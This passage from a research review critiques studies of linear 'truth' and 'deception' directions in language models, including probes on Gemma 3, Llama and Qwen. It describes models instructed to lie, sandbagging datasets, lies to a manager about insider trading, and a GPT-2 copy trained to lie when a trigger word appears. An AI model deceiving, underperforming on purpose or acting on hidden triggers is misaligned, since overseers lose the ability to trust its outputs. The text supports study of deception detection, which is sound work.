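Yu and colleagues conclude that more dimensions generally improve the intervention, but a single direction switched at least 98.6% of answers in every model. As with refusal, a wide cone shows that many directions work, but they may all act through a single direction.

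They also report that the difference in means captures only one facet of truth, because every cone direction after the first was perpendicular to that difference. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these later directions and the difference in means were around 10⁻⁹. Two random directions in the model's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the search procedure almost certainly forced the later directions to be perpendicular.

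It is also unclear whether the cones represent truth. A direction that makes the model say "Yes" to everything would meet both training goals. All three datasets contained only affirmative statements, so they couldn't separate t_G from t_P. Zhao and colleagues handled a similar problem by changing the question so that a word of agreement meant "harmful". Asking the models whether each statement is false would similarly make "Yes" mean "false".

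### General and specific truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) later tested more kinds of truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the other four.

The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. On this second kind, a probe that tracked literal truth would get the labels backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked what the user expects would score near 1, so the observed score fits neither explanation.

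When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data, it did well on every dataset. The probe uses a single direction, so datasets can share a direction even when probes trained on one transfer poorly to another. But its success doesn't show that the model has one general truth variable, because a probe trained on several datasets may add up several specific directions. In the invented model with two contexts, for example, projecting onto (1, 1) recovers the concept in both, even though the model stores it in a different coordinate in each.

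Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain their steering results. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the ratio of the probability the model assigned to a correct answer to the probability it assigned to an incorrect one. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the ratio by only 5% to 7%. The test also covered only factual questions, which may favour directions learned from facts.

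Researchers using iterative nullspace projection (INLP) found five perpendicular directions that each separate true from false statements well in every domain. But the number of directions INLP finds depends on how the model mixes features, so all five could reflect the same few variables.

A low cosine between two truth probes is also weak evidence of separate concepts. Ying and colleagues compared weight vectors w and v with

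wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one of the probes is nearly perfect on that data, the measure comes close to testing the other probe directly, so the 98% is less surprising than it looks. Still, two probes can have a low cosine and give nearly the same scores, because they may differ mainly along directions in which activations hardly vary.

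Truth directions also change with training, layer and task. A probe trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter model before chat training and 0.62 after it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. Instructing a model to judge correctness changed the directions and how well they generalised.

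### Testing deception in Gemma 3

Kumar ran the most direct test of whether deception has one dimension, using Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive responses. In the factual dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer honestly or to give a false answer. The role-play dataset had characters who deceive, and the belief dataset had answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. Kumar recorded the activation at the last token of each response.

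The table shows AUROC on the factual dataset for linear probes that used the top principal components of the activations, and for one that used the full activation.

| Input to the probe | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 component | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 components | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 20 components | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
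| Full activation | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A single dimension is enough to tell the two kinds of response apart within the factual dataset, since the nearly perfect probe on the full activation uses only one direction. Kumar, however, concludes from the low scores with one component that deception has no single direction.

The transfer tests are stronger evidence against a single direction. The next table gives the results for the 27-billion-parameter model.

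| Trained on | Tested on factual | Tested on role-play | Tested on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Belief | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

No probe trained on one dataset worked well on both of the others. The lowest scores don't fit Kumar's description of the kinds of deception as geometrically disjoint. The factual probe's AUROC of 0.147 on the belief dataset means that it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones, and reversing its sign would give 0.853. The probe therefore detects a feature that goes with deception in one dataset and honesty in the other, just as t_P's relation to truth reverses between affirmative and negated statements. The feature could be stylistic, such as the response's confidence or length.

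Kumar checked whether the probes failed because each dataset has a different best layer. Retraining them at the best layer for the target dataset did not help on average, which suggests that the choice of layer isn't the main cause. However, the check for the 27-billion-parameter model starts from a mean transfer score of 0.602, while the six scores in the table average 0.418. These averages should match, and Kumar does not explain the difference.

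A shared direction may also exist despite poor transfer, because training on one dataset can fail to find it. Ying and colleagues saw similar failures on two kinds of lying and overcame them by training on all the data at once. Training on Kumar's three datasets together would show whether one direction works for all of them.

Kumar's last argument about dimension uses PCA on the difference vectors. No component exceeded the 95th percentile of a sign-flip null, either within a dataset or in the pooled data. Kumar infers that deception has no coherent subspace and that probes combine many weak features. However, Kumar does not specify whether the fllipped signs were those of single entries or whole difference vectors. If they were those of whole vectors, the real top eigenvalue would tend to fall below the null values, however strong the signal.

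The reported numbers fit that explanation. In eight comparisons, the real top eigenvalue never exceeded the null's 95th percentile, and the ratio of the two ranged from 0.798 to 1.000. In one comparison, the ratio was only 0.989 even though the first component held 90.2% of the variance. Flipping single entries would normally break up such a strong component, unless it lay almost entirely on a few coordinates. The failure to find significant components is therefore not evidence that deception lacks a low-dimensional subspace.

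It is also doubtful that the factual probes detect deception. Between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe distinguished these responses from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for successful lies. Kumar acknowledges that the probes detect the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than whether the answer is false. An estimate from this dataset may therefore give the dimension of the model's representation of being told to answer falsely.

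Changes in style also disrupted the probes. When Kumar asked the largest model to answer like a pirate, a poet or one of six other characters, the average AUROC fell to 0.485. In a later experiment, a probe trained on four of the styles scored 0.983 on the other four, which Kumar attributes to the more varied training data. But Kumar had also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe trained at layer 34 without the extra styles already averaged about 0.92, so most of the recovery seems to come from the change of layer.

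### Choosing components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of a deception probe that carries over to new situations. They trained probes on role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on lies to a manager about insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They chose each probe's inputs from the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, adding whichever component most improved results on the target dataset.

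| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search kept 15 components on average for the insider trading reports and 14 for sandbagging. It kept 8 for a third dataset, where the model had to confirm or deny its earlier report, but the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 there. With these small subsets of components, probes trained on role-play did almost as well as probes trained on the target data.

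Yoo and Skapars scored the probes on examples left out of the search, but they used labelled lies from the target dataset to choose components. The results are therefore an upper limit on how well the probes would transfer to an unfamiliar kind of lie. In the version without target labels, a language model described each component and judged whether it would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap to the label-based search for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

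The final probe still reads one direction, and the chosen components mainly limit which features of the role-play data it can use. A component may help because it represents deception or because it corrects for something else, so these results don't mean that deception has 8 to 15 dimensions.

The three target datasets also show little sign of sharing a subspace. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full dataset, it selected 13, 7 and 14 components. They report that five components were selected for more than one dataset. If sets of these sizes were drawn at random from 100 components, three or four components would appear in more than one set on average.

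### Knowing the answer and playing a role

Two lies can also be hard to compare because they differ in wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) handled this with a dataset in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The same sentence is a lie when the model knows the answer and honest when it doesn't.

The researchers built two directions without using labelled lies. For the persona direction, a model answered questions while playing 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles, and they took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of roles. For the knowledge direction, they compared 60 questions that the model could answer with 60 that nobody could. They placed the same scripted denial after every question, so the replies did not differ between the two groups.

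The persona direction worked across many kinds of lie in Llama 3.3 70B, with an average AUROC of 0.899 over five datasets. A probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.778 at the same layer. But when lies and honest denials had the same wording, the persona direction lost most of its advantage. The table gives the AUROC on such replies and the level that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

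| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction outperformed random directions clearly in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. On Llama, persona directions seem to respond mainly to how a denial sounds, while the knowledge direction may reflect whether the model knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues do not claim this, because the lies and honest denials answer different questions. An ordinary deception probe also scored 0.779 on Llama's identically worded replies, about the same as the knowledge direction.

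Their random directions are a useful null baseline for any probe. On all replies in Llama's hazardous-question dataset, including those that were not denials, the upper limit for random directions was 0.926. A direction can therefore score above 0.9 there without being related to lying, probably because denials differ from other answers along many directions.

Adding the two directions gave an average AUROC of 0.906 over Llama's five datasets, which was not clearly better than the persona direction alone, though the sum did help with identically worded replies. On Qwen, the same method gave a persona direction that averaged only 0.441 over that model's datasets. Any split between knowledge and persona therefore has to be tested separately in each model.

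### A signature shared between models

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) provides the best evidence that deception has a common form. Activations from different models have different coordinates, so Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on these descriptions in one of three small models detected lies in the other two with an average AUROC of 0.933. When the method of eliciting lies also changed, from a role-play story to a bluffing game, the average was 0.821. Within one model, a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

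These results suggest that small models represent instructed lying about simple facts in a similar way. They don't conflict much with Kumar's failed transfers, because the lies Nyoma studied were more alike. The model was instructed to say something false in both the story and the game, so the probe may detect that instruction despite the different wording.

Prompt length is another possible explanation, since the instructions to lie were longer. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between languages remained perfect, and transfer between two of the three models still reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving the third model, Phi-3, collapsed or reversed. Nyoma leaves open whether length or the padding itself caused this.

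*Rift* also proposes a measure called residual rank, which is easy to mistake for the dimension of deception. For a matrix with one row of activations per token and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, it is

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Residual rank measures how varied the activations are within one text. Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2 small to give wrong answers when a trigger word appeared, and another to always give the same wrong answers. Residual rank was 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the copy that was always wrong and 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict between the lie and the knowledge stored in the model.

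The trigger word is a simpler explanation. It added tokens only to the triggered prompts, and residual rank tends to rise with the number of tokens, starting from zero for texts of eight tokens or fewer. In a later test on Qwen2.5 1.5B, padding the honest prompts reduced the gap between lies and honest answers but didn't remove it. However, the padding repeated a single word, so it added less variety than the instructions it was meant to match.

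### Whether "deception" names one variable

A lie is a mismatch between what a model believes and what it asserts. Suppose b is +1 if the model believes a claim and −1 if it believes the opposite, and s is +1 if it asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. If the activation contains only (b, s), lies are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and honest statements are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). This is the pattern described earlier, which a small neural network can detect but a linear probe can't.

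A linear probe can detect lies of both kinds only if the model also represents the mismatch, bs, or something correlated with it. Models plausibly represent such products, because t_P already encodes the product of truth and polarity. A dataset can also make the problem easier by holding one of the variables fixed. If every reply is a denial of knowledge, the probe can identify the lies by detecting whether the model knows the answer. If every lie is a false statement and every honest reply is true, a truth direction is enough. If every lie follows an instruction to deceive, the probe can detect the instruction instead.

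If the probes rely on different variables, that would explain much of what these studies found. Each probe would be nearly perfect on its training data but would often fail on other datasets, and it would score below chance where its variable correlated with honesty instead of deception. Training on several datasets together could still find one direction that works on all of them, by summing the variables. This explanation fits the evidence better than a single deception variable does, but a model could also have a deception variable.

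To look for a deception direction, a researcher could vary the instruction, the model's belief and the assertion independently, which gives eight combinations. Some would be hard to produce, such as a lie that nobody asked for, and Kumar had to abandon a sandbagging dataset because the models almost never complied. A deception direction should separate the four combinations in which belief and assertion differ from the four in which they match, whatever the instruction. Directions for knowledge, truth or the instruction would each misclassify some of the eight.

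Interventions would then show whether the model uses the direction. Results so far are mixed and come from small tests. When Al Zami and colleagues added the persona direction to Llama, the model revealed an unfavourable fact less often in 27 role-play scenarios, and its average disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20. The steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive roles, so the direction may have changed the character the model was playing more than its honesty. Nyoma added a lie direction to honest runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but the model didn't give a plausible false answer in any of the eight cases. Subtracting the direction from deceptive runs never restored the true answer.
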